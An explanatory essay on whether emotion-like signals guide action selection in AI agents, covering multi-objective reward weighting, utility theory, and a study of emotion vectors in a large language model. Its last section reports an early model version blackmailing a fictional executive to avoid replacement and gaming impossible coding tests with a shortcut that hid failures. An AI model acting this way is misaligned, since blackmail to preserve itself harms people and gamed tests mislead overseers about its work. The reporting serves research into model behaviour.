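Gros gives formulas and examples but reports no experiments with machines or people. The 2021 paper outlines an experiment in which people would divide their time freely among tasks that differed in complexity and difficulty. Researchers would then check whether the mix each person chose matched an earlier assessment of their character. Gros warns that this would be hard to test because the theory fixes only long-term averages, so a participant who spent a whole afternoon on one task would not refute it.

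The rule for choosing activities is general, but the ratings are less so. A test for boredom based on the chance of winning works for games like Go and chess, in which both players see the whole board and luck plays no part. A designer who added the chat room would have to write a new test for boring conversations. The rest of the scheme would then work without changes, which is the kind of extension Gros wanted.

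The formula also doesn't guarantee variety. If the chat room were satisfying 50% of the time, challenging 30% and boring 20%, the agent could chat forever and still match its character perfectly.

The greatest difficulty is choosing the character. If a delivery company sets its robot's target for challenge too high, the robot will keep looking for difficult streets, and nothing in the scheme will detect the mistake. A target for boredom also doesn't help a robot that is about to run out of power. In the 2009 paper, Gros assigned such emergencies to a separate layer that keeps "survival variables", such as battery charge, within set limits.

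### Learning priorities from a survival reward

Liu and colleagues have an agent learn its own priorities. They use multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which the agent receives a separate reward for each objective at every step. To choose between actions, the agent needs a weight for each objective. The weights are zero or more and add up to 1. Usually a person sets them, and they stay fixed.

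The agent has two parts, which Liu and colleagues train separately. The inner controller learns how to act under any set of weights, using an existing method called Envelope Q-learning. They then freeze it, so that it learns nothing more. An outer network looks at the current state *s* and produces the weights **w**, and the inner controller takes the action

$$a=\arg\max_{a'}\;\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{Q}(s,a',\mathbf{w}),\qquad \mathbf{w}=e(s)$$

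Here **Q** lists the expected future reward for each objective, and *e* is the outer network. The rule multiplies each expected reward by its weight, adds up the results and picks the action with the highest total.

Suppose a delivery robot expects 10 for achievement and −8 for energy if it delivers now, and 2 and 6 if it recharges. With equal weights, delivering scores 1 and recharging 4, so it recharges. If the weights are 0.9 for achievement and 0.1 for energy, delivering scores 8.2 and recharging 2.4, so it delivers. (In the real system, the expected rewards also change with the weights.)

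The outer network receives a reward of 1 for every step the agent survives and no reward for achievement, energy or safety, so it has to learn when each of these helps the agent survive longer. Liu and colleagues base this design on Moors's goal-directed theory of emotion, with survival as the highly valued goal and the inner controller's policies as competing strategies for achieving it.

### Two grid worlds

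In the first test, the agent moves around a three-by-three grid that contains a fruit tree and a box of one to three batteries. It starts with 6 units of energy and uses one for every action. Each fruit is worth 5 for achievement, and a battery restores the agent's energy. The game ends when the agent runs out of energy or asks for help. The second test uses a four-by-four grid with two trees and a danger zone, and adds safety as an objective. Entering the centre of the danger zone ends the game at once, and entering any of the surrounding squares ends it half the time.

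Liu and colleagues compared the learned weights with fixed weights and with two simple rules for changing them. They also trained an agent directly to survive, with no weights or inner controller.

| How the agent sets its priorities | Steps survived, small grid | Fruits, small grid | Steps survived, large grid | Fruits, large grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned weights | 14.97 | 1.37 | 14.81 | 0.76 |
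| Energy first while any batteries are left | 14.53 | 1.24 | 14.39 | 1.12 |
| Energy first when charge is 3 or less | 11.81 | 1.47 | 13.62 | 1.78 |
| Fixed weights that survived longest | 12.88 | 1.75 | 14.24 | 0.45 |
| None (trained directly to survive) | 16.00 | 0.09 | 16.26 | 0.03 |

The learned weights did better than any fixed weights, so it helps to change priorities with the situation. But on the small grid, a one-line rule that put energy first while any batteries were left achieved about four fifths of the learned weights' improvement over the best fixed weights. The more obvious rule, to look for energy when the charge is low, did worse than fixed equal weights. A hunger signal that simply switches on at 20% battery could have the same problem.

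On the large grid, the learned weights beat the better rule by 0.42 steps. The length of these games had a standard deviation of about 9.5 steps, so it would take thousands of games to establish such a small difference.

The agent trained directly to survive lasted longest on both grids. Liu and colleagues note that it collected hardly any fruit, whereas the agent with learned weights kept a richer range of behaviour. That range is an advantage only if someone wants the fruit collected. The survival reward gave no credit for fruit, and the agent with learned weights collected less of it as the outer network trained. The fruit collecting that remained came from the inner controller.

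The inner controller may also have made the agent more likely to ask for help. On the small grid, the agent with learned weights asked for help in 64% of games, while the agent trained directly to survive did so in only 3% and otherwise ran until its battery was flat. A robot's owner would probably prefer the call for help. The survival reward was the same for both outcomes, but the inner controller's training had penalised running out of energy.

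### How much the weights can cost

An agent that can act only through weights can't do anything the inner controller would not do under some set of weights. Liu and colleagues proved a limit on how much survival reward this can lose. Leaving out a factor that equals 1, their bound is

$$\max_s\big[v^*(s)-v_w(s)\big]\;\le\;\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\;\varepsilon\;\max_s v^*(s)$$

where *v\*(s)* is the highest total reward that any policy could expect from state *s*, and *v*_w*(s)* is the highest that an agent could expect by choosing weights. The discount γ was 0.99 in the experiments. The error ε measures, in the worst state, how far the best policy's action probabilities are from the closest ones the inner controller can produce.

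If some set of weights leads to the best action in every state, ε is 0 and the agent loses nothing by using weights. Otherwise the bound gives no useful estimate of the loss. There is always a best policy that takes a single action in each state, and if there is even one state where no weights produce that action, ε is 2. The bound is then 99 × 2 = 198 times the best possible value, but an agent whose rewards are never negative can't lose more than the whole value.

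The agent with learned weights survived 6% fewer steps than the directly trained agent on the small grid and 9% fewer on the large grid. Liu and colleagues attribute this gap to the limits of the inner controller, but the outer network may also have learned imperfect weights. They acknowledge that a small change in the weights may leave the action unchanged or change it abruptly, which makes gradual learning harder. The small grid has only about 70,000 states, so a researcher could calculate the best weights exactly and measure how much each cause contributes to the gap.

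These results don't test Gros's claim that agents can't maximise utility over a lifetime. A lifetime in these grids is about 15 steps, and direct maximisation worked best. A fairer test would need a world so large and varied that an agent trained on the overall goal alone could not learn what to do.

### Is a learned weighting an emotion?

Liu and colleagues call the learned weighting an "emotional preference". They mean only that the weights change the priority of competing goals, which is one thing emotions do in people. They do not claim that the agent feels anything or that any set of weights amounts to fear or happiness.

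The network seems to switch between goals as the agent's needs change. In one game on the small grid, it put nearly all the weight on energy for about five steps, shifted to achievement once the agent had a battery, and returned to energy as the charge ran low. Over 1,000 games, 93% of the states in which it put almost all the weight on achievement had no batteries left. This resembles Simon's account of emotion, in which an urgent need interrupts the current goal and replaces it. However, the network updates its weights at every step, so it needs no interrupt.

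However, a high weight on energy does not always mean that the agent is seeking energy. On the large grid, the outer network sometimes put all the weight on energy when there were no batteries left to collect. Liu and colleagues explain that with this weighting, the inner controller usually collects the batteries and then asks for help, which ends the game. It therefore had little training in states with low energy and no batteries. Its actions in those states happened to keep the agent alive, and the outer network learned to make use of them.

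Moors provides a stricter test in an abstract on PhilPeople, which lists what a theory of emotion should explain: mental and bodily aspects, valence, intensity, urgency, automaticity and irrationality. The weights vary in strength, and the network produces them automatically, but they have no valence. A second network, the critic, estimates how long the agent will survive, which is closer to a feeling of how well things are going. But Liu and colleagues use the critic only to train the agent, not to choose its actions.

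The weights also depend only on the agent's current state, so an agent that escaped from danger and returned to an earlier state would have the same priorities as before. The energy weight stayed high for about three steps at a time, but only because the situation that raised it lasted that long. *Emotions as Durative Dynamic State for Action Selection* instead treats emotions as lasting states whose intensities change over time. A robot with such states could stay cautious for a while after a near miss. Liu and colleagues suggest adding an internal state of this kind to their network.

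The weights are not emotions in the appraisal theorists' sense, because they do not identify what has gone wrong. A high weight on energy could mean that the charge is low, that a battery is within reach or that the network has found another quirk. Calling the weights "learned priorities" would be just as accurate and would not change how the agent behaves.

Moors might not object to dropping the word "emotional". *Kinds of Goal-Directed Processes and Kinds of Values* (2026) reports that Moors finds no solid difference in mechanism between emotional behaviour and other goal-directed behaviour. On that view, Liu and colleagues' agent is as good a candidate for emotion as any other agent pursuing a highly valued goal, but calling it emotional explains nothing more. According to *Author Reply* (2026), Scarantino, Bonard, Pacherie and Prinz all resist Moors's conclusion that science can do without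 the concept of emotion. If they are right, a designer who wants an emotional agent will have to build in something besides the weights.

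## Can every feeling-driven agent be described as maximising a utility or reward?

An observer can describe nearly any agent as if it were maximising a number, as long as the number may depend on everything that has happened so far. If such a description always exists, fear, hunger and boredom may be only ways of working out that number, and a designer could leave them out and compute it directly. But engineers usually give a learning agent a fixed reward for each kind of step, and some simple agents with feelings can't be described as maximising any reward of that kind.

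### The utility theorem

The main argument for utility is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. It concerns preferences between lotteries, which are options with a known probability for each outcome. If *A* and *C* are lotteries, *pA* + (1 − *p*)*C* is the lottery that gives *A* with probability *p* and *C* otherwise. The theorem assumes that preferences satisfy four axioms.

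| Axiom | What it requires of the agent |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Given any two lotteries, it prefers one or is indifferent |
| Transitivity | If it likes *A* at least as much as *B*, and *B* at least as much as *C*, it likes *A* at least as much as *C* |
| Independence | It likes *A* at least as much as *B* exactly when it likes *pA* + (1 − *p*)*C* at least as much as *pB* + (1 − *p*)*C*, for every *C* and every *p* between 0 and 1 |
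| Continuity | If it ranks *B* between *A* and *C*, some *p* makes it indifferent between *B* and *pA* + (1 − *p*)*C* |

If an agent's preferences satisfy all four conditions, there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The converse also holds. Multiplying the function by a positive number or adding a constant doesn't change any choice, and the function is otherwise unique.

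We can derive the delivery robot's utilities from its preferences. Its best outcome is an on-time delivery and its worst is a flat battery, so we can assign these utilities of 1 and 0. By continuity, the robot is indifferent between a late delivery and some lottery over those two outcomes. If that lottery gives a 14 in 15 chance of an on-time delivery, a late delivery has a utility of 14/15. Multiplying by 60 and subtracting 50 turns the three utilities into the familiar 10 for an on-time delivery, −50 for a flat battery and 6 for a late delivery.

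The proof does not depend on how the robot came to have its preferences, whether by calculation or from a fear signal that grows as the battery drains. If its choices satisfy the axioms, they are the choices a utility maximiser would make.

### From utility to reward

The reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which is that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what has to be true of a goal for this to hold. They apply the four axioms to histories, which are whole sequences of observations and actions. The axioms give each history *h* a utility, and the reward for a new step *t* can then be the change in utility:

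$$r(t;h)=u(h\cdot t)-u(h)$$

Here *h·t* is the history with the new step added. The rewards along any history add up to its utility plus a constant, so an agent that maximises one maximises the other. Homeostatic agents define reward in the same way, as the fall in their drive.

However, the reward for a step may depend on everything before it. Bowling and colleagues note that a limited agent may be unable to compute such a reward because it would need to remember its entire past. Most reinforcement learning agents instead use a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step. A goal has a Markov reward only if it also satisfies a fifth axiom. Putting the same step *t* in front of two histories must multiply the difference between their utilities by a factor γ(*t*), between 0 and 1, that depends only on that step.

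An agent that likes variety breaks the fifth axiom, because it prefers Go after a game of chess and chess after a game of Go. The axiom allows the first game to shrink the difference in utility between Go and chess, but not to reverse it.

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) make the bolder claim that intelligence and all its abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. For example, a squirrel that minimises its hunger needs perception to identify good nuts, memory to find the ones it has buried, and enough social intelligence to mislead thieves. They suggest considering emotions in the same way. If they are right, an agent might acquire feelings because feelings help it earn reward, so feelings and reward would not be rival explanations of its behaviour.

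Silver and colleagues also point out that a designer can encode any behaviour by choosing a reward to induce it. For example, the designer could give a robot a reward of 1 whenever it does what a frightened robot would do, and 0 otherwise. Every feeling-driven agent can be described as maximising a reward in this way, but the description explains nothing, because the designer has to know what a frightened robot would do before writing the reward.

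### Overheating and suffocation

Solms and colleagues argue that an agent with several needs can't reduce them to one total. For example, an animal in a burning building might score 8 out of 10 for overheating and 8 out of 10 for suffocation. If these needs were simply added together, the animal could lower its total of 16 out of 20 by avoiding the flames, but it would still suffocate if it didn't look for air.

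This is a good argument against adding. Say that either need kills the animal at 10, and that by moving away from the flames it lowers its overheating to 4 while its suffocation rises to 10. Its total need has fallen from 16 to 14, and it is dead. But a utility does not have to be a sum. If *x* and *y* are the two needs, the animal could instead maximise

$$U=(10-x)(10-y)$$

This is 4 at the start and 0 after the fatal move. It is 0 whenever either need reaches 10, so an agent that maximised it would keep both needs below 10.

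Solms and colleagues allow for this reply. They reject a "simple weighted sum", but they grant that an agent must finally choose between policies by a single criterion, which in their design is expected free energy. They require only that the agent compute this number from a model that keeps its needs distinct. The product above meets this condition, because an agent that stored only the total of 16 could not calculate it. The argument therefore gives designers a good reason to store needs separately, but it doesn't count against choosing by one number.

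### Feelings that break the axioms

Disappointment is harder to reconcile with the theorem. Suppose a robot chooses by the feelings it expects to have, as in Mellers's decision affect theory, and elation counts half as much as disappointment. If it has a chance *p* of winning *x* and otherwise wins nothing, its expected feeling is *px* − ½*xp*(1 − *p*).

| Option | Expected feeling |
|---|---|
| 7.3 for certain | 7.3 |
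| 0.8 chance of 10 | 7.2 |
| 0.5 chance of 7.3 | 2.74 |
| 0.4 chance of 10 | 2.8 |

The robot prefers a certain 7.3 to a 0.8 chance of 10. If both options are then halved in probability, with nothing won otherwise, the choice is between a 0.5 chance of 7.3 and a 0.4 chance of 10. Under the independence axiom the robot should still prefer the 7.3 option, but it now prefers the 10 option. No utility function of the amount won can explain both choices as maximising expected utility.

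A defender of utility can describe the outcomes in more detail, so that winning nothing after a good chance of winning 10 counts as a different outcome from winning nothing after a poor chance. Expected utility then fits the robot's choices again. But the outcomes now include the robot's feelings, so an observer has to know how the robot feels before predicting what it will choose.

Describing fear-driven choices as utility maximisation can also require a very odd utility function. In Rottenstreich and Hsee's experiment, the typical answers were $7 to avoid a 1% chance of an electric shock and $10 to avoid a 99% chance. Someone willing to pay those amounts would be maximising expected utility only if losing $10 were 99 times as bad for them as losing $7.

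Strict priorities conflict with the continuity axiom. Suppose a delivery robot puts pedestrians' safety before everything else. It prefers delivering to staying at the depot if nobody can get hurt, but it stays if there is any chance of an injury, however small. No probability of injury makes it indifferent between the two, so no utility function represents its preferences. In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues use such orderings as evidence that a single number can't express every goal. The mathematician Melvin Hausner dropped the axiom in 1953 and obtained utilities with several dimensions, which an agent can compare in order of priority.

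A large penalty for injury often gives the same choices as a strict priority on avoiding it. This holds for any penalty above 10 million if the injury risks of any two routes are either equal or at least one in a million apart, and their other benefits differ by at most 10. The choices can differ when the gap in risk is smaller. A robot with a strict priority would give up every delivery to avoid a one-in-a-trillion chance of an injury, which few owners would want.

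Bowling and colleagues use an abstract example to show that a limit on average risk breaks independence. Suppose the robot's owner accepts at most a 10% chance of a flat battery. A route worth 10 with a 20% risk is not allowed, so the robot takes a safe route worth 6. If the robot instead goes out only when a coin lands heads, the risky route has an overall risk of 10%, which is allowed, and an expected worth of 5, compared with 3 for the safe route. The robot's preference between the routes has reversed only because it may have to stay at home.

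Completeness can also fail, because an agent may be unable to compare some of its goals. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that accepting the reward hypothesis means excluding such goals. Gros's example of chess and a chat room may be such a case. If an agent is merely indifferent between them, a slightly better chess program should make it prefer chess. If it still has no preference, it was not indifferent, and no single utility can represent its attitude. It could still choose by another rule, such as favouring the activity that provides the emotion it has had too little of lately.

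### One reward or several

Designers who combine several objectives into one reward usually give each a weight and add them up. Vamplew and colleagues object that some good compromises are not the best choice under any weights. Suppose a robot can take three routes. The fastest scores 10 for speed and 0 for quiet, the quietest scores 0 for speed and 10 for quiet, and the compromise scores 4 for each. If the weights add up to 1, the compromise always totals 4, while the fastest or the quietest route totals at least 5. The robot therefore never chooses the compromise, even though an owner who needs a little of each may prefer it.

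Multiplying speed by quiet solves this problem, just as multiplying solved the burning-building problem. The compromise scores 16 and the other routes score 0. But the robot can't collect this product as a fixed reward on each stretch of road, because the value of driving quietly on one stretch depends on how fast it has been on earlier stretches. It needs either a reward that depends on its history or a state that records its progress.

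Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology. Evolution selects for reproduction alone, but animals pursue food, water, company and much else. Even if the brain compares these on a single scale, their relative values change, so a hungry animal values food more. This is weaker evidence against a single utility, because the utility can take hunger as an input, as it does in a homeostatic agent. Vamplew and colleagues accept that an agent trained on one reward might develop several internal signals of its own, but think it is more practical to build them in.

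### Why no fixed reward favours half Go and half chess

Gros's agent is a simple test of what a fixed reward can do. In the earlier example, it exactly met its targets of 0.5 for satisfaction, 0.3 for challenge and 0.2 for boredom by playing Go and chess equally often.

Now replace the character with a fixed reward for each emotion: *w*_S for satisfaction, *w*_C for challenge and *w*_B for boredom. If a share *q* of the games are Go, and each game brings the emotions as often as before, the average reward per game is

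$$R(q)=q\,(0.4w_S+0.5w_C+0.1w_B)+(1-q)(0.6w_S+0.1w_C+0.3w_B)$$

Collecting the terms that contain *q* gives

$$R(q)=0.6w_S+0.1w_C+0.3w_B+q\,(0.4w_C-0.2w_S-0.2w_B)$$

This is a straight line in *q*. If it slopes upwards, the agent should play only Go, and if it slopes downwards, only chess. If it is flat, every mix is equally good. For example, with rewards of 3 for satisfaction, 2 for challenge and 1 for boredom, the agent earns an average of 2.3 from either game. With a fixed reward, the half-and-half mix can therefore be one of the best mixes, but never the only best one.

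Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) found similar limits in general in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. In an example adapted from one of theirs, an agent plays Go or chess in the morning and again in the evening, and its owner wants it to play each game once, in either order. Suppose that the reward depends only on the time of day and the game, and that both acceptable orders earn the same total, *V*. Playing Go twice and playing chess twice use the same four rewards as the two acceptable orders, so their totals add up to 2*V*. At least one of them must then earn *V* or more, so the reward cannot make both worse than the acceptable orders. If the agent remembers its morning game, the owner can solve the problem by rewarding it for switching.

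Such cases are not rare. Abel and colleagues generated random tasks in small simulated worlds, typically with four states and three actions. Each task was a set of acceptable policies. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no Markov reward that made all the acceptable policies equally good and every other policy worse. Fewer tasks had a suitable reward when the acceptable policies within each task differed more from each other.

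*Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) shows how to get around this limit. Zahavy and colleagues describe a policy by how often it leads the agent to take each action in each state. An ordinary reward goal is a linear function of these frequencies, like the line for Go and chess. A convex goal can curve like a bowl, with its lowest point at a mixture. They prove that some convex goals have no equivalent fixed reward, but that an agent can still achieve them with a reward that changes as it gains experience.

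For Gros's agent, their method gives a reward of *Pᵢ*/*Eᵢ* for emotion *i*, where *Pᵢ* is its target frequency and *Eᵢ* is its frequency so far. The reward is higher when the agent has had the emotion less often than the target.

| Games so far | Reward for satisfaction | Reward for challenge | Reward for boredom | Average for the next game of Go | Average for the next game of chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
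| Only chess | 0.83 | 3.00 | 0.67 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| Only Go | 1.25 | 0.60 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| Half of each | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If the agent always plays the game that currently yields more, its overall mix of the two games approaches half and half. Engineers already use goals of this kind for other purposes. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) gives the example of imitation learning, in which an agent minimises the divergence between its own behaviour and an expert's.

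The method works only if the agent treats the current rewards as fixed. An agent that could foresee how they change would get more reward by depriving itself. If it played 1,000 games of chess and then 1,000 games of Go, it would get about 1 for each game of chess, then 1.9 for the first game of Go, falling towards 1 as challenge became less rare. An agent that alternated between the games would end with the same mix but get only about 1 per game. A designer can remove the incentive for deprivation by rewarding the agent for each fall in the divergence between its character and its experience. These rewards add up to the first divergence minus the last, so the agent gains nothing extra by depriving itself.

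Gros's agent can therefore be described as maximising a reward, but only if that reward depends on how often the agent has recently been satisfied, challenged or bored. A record of those feelings is already most of what the agent contains under Gros's theory.

### Describing an agent and building one

The utility theorem proves that a utility function exists, but it gives no method for finding the function or computing it in time. Silver and colleagues include the difficulty of deciding in time in their definition of the problem. In their example, a lion attacks an agent that is still deciding whether to run. Two agents could make the same choices whenever they had enough time, but only the one with a fast alarm might survive when time is short.

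A designer also has to know where the agent will work. Abel and colleagues give algorithms that, for a small, fully known world, quickly find a suitable Markov reward or show that none exists. They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several worlds but no single reward that works in all of them. For example, a reward that makes a robot appropriately cautious in one city may not do so in another.

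The table compares six designs, all of which choose by some number in the end.

| Design | What it stores | What its signal indicates | Cost of choosing | Response to a new goal | Ease of inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner that maximises expected utility | actions, probabilities and utilities | the total worth of each plan | high, and rises steeply with the length of the plan | plans again with new utilities | good, if people can read its model |
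| Q-learning with one reward | one value for each action in each state | the expected total reward | low after training | has to learn new values | poor |
| Learner with several rewards | a value for each objective, and weights | what each action offers each objective | low after longer training | changes the weights, if it already tracks the right objectives | shows the trade-offs |
| Appraisal planner such as EMA | a plan with its causal links | which goal is at risk, how likely the harm is and whether the agent can prevent it | moderate, since it searches for repairs to one threat at a time | appraises and plans again | good, since people can trace an emotion to an event |
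| Homeostatic learner | levels of its needs, set points and learned values | how much an event reduced its drive | low after training | adapts to familiar changes in need, but has to learn new set points | shows needs, but not why an action has its value |
| Gros's agent | its character and the emotions each activity has brought | which experience it has lacked | low | tries the new activity and records how it went | good for the choice of activity, but not for moves within it |

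Designs with several signals have their clearest advantage when something unexpected happens. Vamplew and colleagues imagine a parrot flying loose in an automated factory. An agent that tracks animal safety, human safety, product damage and output separately can recognise that it has never had to trade the parrot's life against production, and can ask a person or shut down safely. An agent that stores only one total cannot detect that the trade-off is new. Afterwards, it could explain its action only by reporting that the action had the highest value.

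Like EMA's repairs, this advantage does not depend on a theory of emotion. Appraisal adds information about an event that a list of objectives may leave out, such as who caused it and whether the agent can reverse it. To get that information, the agent must maintain a model of its situation, which may be more than a simple robot needs.

### Are emotions value functions?

Some prominent AI researchers think machine learning already has a close counterpart to emotion. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) proposes an agent that tries to minimise its "energy", a single number that measures its discomfort. The intrinsic cost, a module that training can't change, computes present discomfort from things such as pain and hunger. A second module, the critic, learns from experience to predict future discomfort. The agent uses a model of the world to predict the results of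 possible action sequences, then carries out the beginning of the sequence with the lowest predicted discomfort.

In a passage quoted in the critique *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, LeCun suggests that pain and hunger may correspond to the intrinsic cost, and fear and elation to the critic's predictions. He concludes that such agents will inevitably have an equivalent of emotions. For example, the delivery robot at 20% battery has a low intrinsic cost because it has suffered no harm yet, but its critic predicts a high cost if it sets out.

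Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, takes a similar view in Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (2025). He describes emotions as "some kind of a value function thing", but doubts that machine learning has a great analogy for them. A value function gives early feedback. A chess player who loses a piece knows that something went wrong before the game ends. Likewise, a program that has followed an unpromising line of reasoning for a thousand steps could learn to avoid it without waiting for a wrong answer.

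The comparison explains why fear comes before the harm, has a valence, and saves an agent from working out every consequence. It may also explain the airline passenger's recalcitrant fear, since a model of the world can change immediately while a critic trained on past experience keeps predicting disaster.

A value function explains much less about what distinguishes one emotion from another. A critic could give the same number for a risky delivery and a costly toll, or for a threat and a loss. LeCun's agent could recover some of the difference because its world model represents the imagined future in which the battery dies. Its configurator module also prepares perception, prediction and action for the task at hand, much as fear prepares an animal. The counterpart of fear in this design is therefore the critic, the world model and the configurator together, and the value function supplies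 only the valence. Anger would also need a representation of who was to blame.

Sutskever more carefully suggests that emotions modulate the human value function in ways that evolution has hard-coded, which differs from saying that they are the value function. Hunger, for example, would raise the value of food, as it does in a homeostatic agent, without itself being an estimate of future reward. Sutskever adds that emotions may be useful in so many situations because they are simple, though they also mislead people, as hunger does when people are surrounded by food.

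As evidence, Sutskever recalls reading about a man who, like Damasio's patients, stopped feeling emotions after brain damage. The man took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever also tells Patel that an agent can do anything without a value function that it can do with one, only more slowly. But if the man had lost only something that sped up his decisions, he should still have made good ones eventually. That loss would explain the hours spent on socks but not the bad financial decisions.

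## Do emotion-like states steer the choices of language models?

If the agents described so far have emotions, it is because a designer built them in. Engineers train large language models to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of human writing, without programming in fear or anger. But what people write depends on how they feel. A furious customer sends a different email from a contented one, and a desperate character in a novel takes risks that a calm one avoids. A model that predicts such text well probably has to represent the emotions behind it.

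Developers then train the model to answer as an assistant, in effect one more character. Many assistants also work as agents that send emails and write programs. If the representations that help a model predict what desperate characters say and do also affect what the assistant does, emotions may influence action selection in machines that nobody designed to have them. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, tested this on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic.

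### How to find an emotion vector

They began with 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For each word, the model wrote one-paragraph stories about a character who feels that emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics. This gave 205,200 stories in all. They then ran the stories back through the model and recorded its internal activity.

A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, which its layers revise one after another. Sofroniew and colleagues averaged these numbers over each story, starting at the 50th token, when the emotion should be apparent. The emotion vector for emotion *e* is

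$$v_e=\bar h_e-\bar h$$

where *h̄ₑ* is the average activity over the stories about *e*, and *h̄* is the average over all the emotions. The subtraction removes whatever the stories have in common, such as being short pieces of fiction.

The result could still reflect something other than emotion. As a control, they recorded the model's activity on emotionally neutral text and found the main directions in which it varied, enough to account for half of the variation. They then removed these directions, *p*ₖ, from every vector:

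$$v_e\;\leftarrow\;v_e-\sum_k (v_e\cdot p_k)\,p_k$$

On a large collection of other documents, each vector was most active in passages about the matching emotion. In another test, a user wrote that they had taken Tylenol for back pain, and only the dose varied, from safe to life-threatening. As the dose rose, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active. Since the wording was otherwise the same, the vectors were not just detecting emotional vocabulary.

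The vectors are also arranged much as psychologists would expect. The direction along which they vary most has a correlation of 0.81 with human ratings of valence, and the next direction has a correlation of 0.66 with ratings of arousal. Sofroniew and colleagues do not find this surprising, since even a simple analysis of the emotion words might show the same pattern. This arrangement is evidence that the model represents emotion concepts, but not that it uses them to make choices.

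### Choosing between activities

To test whether the vectors affect choice, Sofroniew and colleagues listed 64 activities and asked the model which it would prefer in each of the 4,032 ordered pairs. They used the answers to give each activity an Elo score, the kind of rating chess players get from their results against one another. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583.

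They then measured how active each vector was while the model read about each activity. Activation of the "blissful" vector correlated with the Elo scores at 0.71, and activation of the "hostile" vector at −0.74. These correlations do not prove that the vectors affect preferences. A harmful request might activate the "hostile" vector and also lead the model to refuse, without the activation causing the refusal or the reverse.

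The next experiment therefore used steering, which means adding a vector to the model's internal activity to see how its behaviour changes:

$$h'=h+s\,N\,\frac{v_e}{\lVert v_e\rVert}$$

Here *h* is the model's activation at a token, *N* is the activation's typical size, and *s* is the steering strength. Sofroniew and colleagues set *s* to 0.5 and steered the model while it read half of the activities, with the other half as a control. Steering with "blissful" raised the steered activities' scores by 212 on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, the model would now choose an activity it had previously chosen half the time over another about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile".

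They repeated this with 35 vectors. The more strongly a vector had correlated with preference, the more steering with it shifted preferences (correlation 0.85). This is good evidence that the vectors can cause preferences, because a single coincidence could not explain the pattern across 35 emotions.

The vectors work here much as Damasio thought somatic markers do, by making an option seem good or bad before the agent chooses. But steering might also change how the model interprets an activity, so that formatting tables, for example, seems like part of a hostile scheme. In addition, the model only stated its preferences and did not carry out any of the activities.

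### Blackmail and impossible tests

Other experiments involved actions. In one, the model plays an email assistant named Alex at a fictional company. It learns from the company's emails that another AI system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. It can use the affair to blackmail the executive.

Anthropic's research summary *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) reports that an early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 chose blackmail in 22% of trials across a set of such scenarios. The released version rarely does so. The "desperate" vector was active when the model read the executive's pleas to a colleague to keep quiet. It became active again as the model wrote its reasoning, and peaked when the model wrote that only seven minutes remained and chose blackmail.

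*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that the model chose blackmail in 72% of trials when steered toward "desperate" and away from "calm", and never when steered the opposite way. Adding a large amount of desperation shows only that desperation can cause blackmail, but the drop to zero when it was removed suggests that the model's ordinary level had contributed to the 22% rate without steering. Calm might also have worked in another way, for instance by making the model less likely to take any drastic step.

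Other emotions changed what the model did as well as how often it chose blackmail. A moderate amount of "angry" increased blackmail, but a large amount led the model to reveal the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. Reducing "nervous" also increased blackmail, as if the model had lost an inhibition. These results are hard to explain if the vectors only make options seem better or worse, because "angry" and "nervous" both have negative valence, yet blackmail increased when a moderate amount of "angry" was added and when "nervous" was reduced.

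In another set of tests, the model had to write programs that met impossible requirements. One task was to add up a list of numbers faster than any correct program could. The model's first solution was correct but too slow. It then found that all the test lists shared a mathematical property, and used a shortcut that passed the tests but would fail on other lists. The "desperate" vector became more active after each failure, peaked when the model considered cheating, and subsided once the tests passed. Steering with "desperate" made such cheating more common, and steering with "calm" made it less common.

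When the experimenters reduced "calm", the model cheated more often and its text became agitated, with outbursts in capital letters. When they increased "desperate", cheating rose by just as much, but in some cases the model's written reasoning stayed methodical and showed no sign of emotion, so a person reading only the text would have missed the state that was driving the choice.

### An emotion for each passage

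The emotion vectors that Sofroniew and colleagues studied represent whichever emotion is relevant to the current or upcoming text. They found no lasting emotional state in the vectors' activity, whereas a frightened person usually stays frightened for a while. If the assistant writes a story about a grieving widow, the vectors represent the widow's emotions and may return to representing the assistant's when the story ends.

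The vector readings also change between the user's message and the assistant's reply. In a set of conversations where the two should differ in emotion, such as one where the user is afraid of AI, the readings at the end of the message and the start of the reply correlated at only 0.11. The reading at the start of the reply, before the model had written any of it, predicted the reply's emotional content with a correlation of 0.87, compared with 0.59 for the reading at the end of the user's message.

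The emotion relevant to a passage can still depend on what came before. In one test, a user writes that their marriage has been either really hard or really good lately, then describes an anniversary party in the same words. In the model's later layers, the "happy" vector was more active after "good", even on the shared words about the party. The model can look back at earlier tokens whenever it produces a new one, so it can reconstruct the assistant's situation without storing a mood. A delivery robot run by a language model might then become "afraid" again each time it read in its log that the battery was low, though no level of fear would persist between messages.

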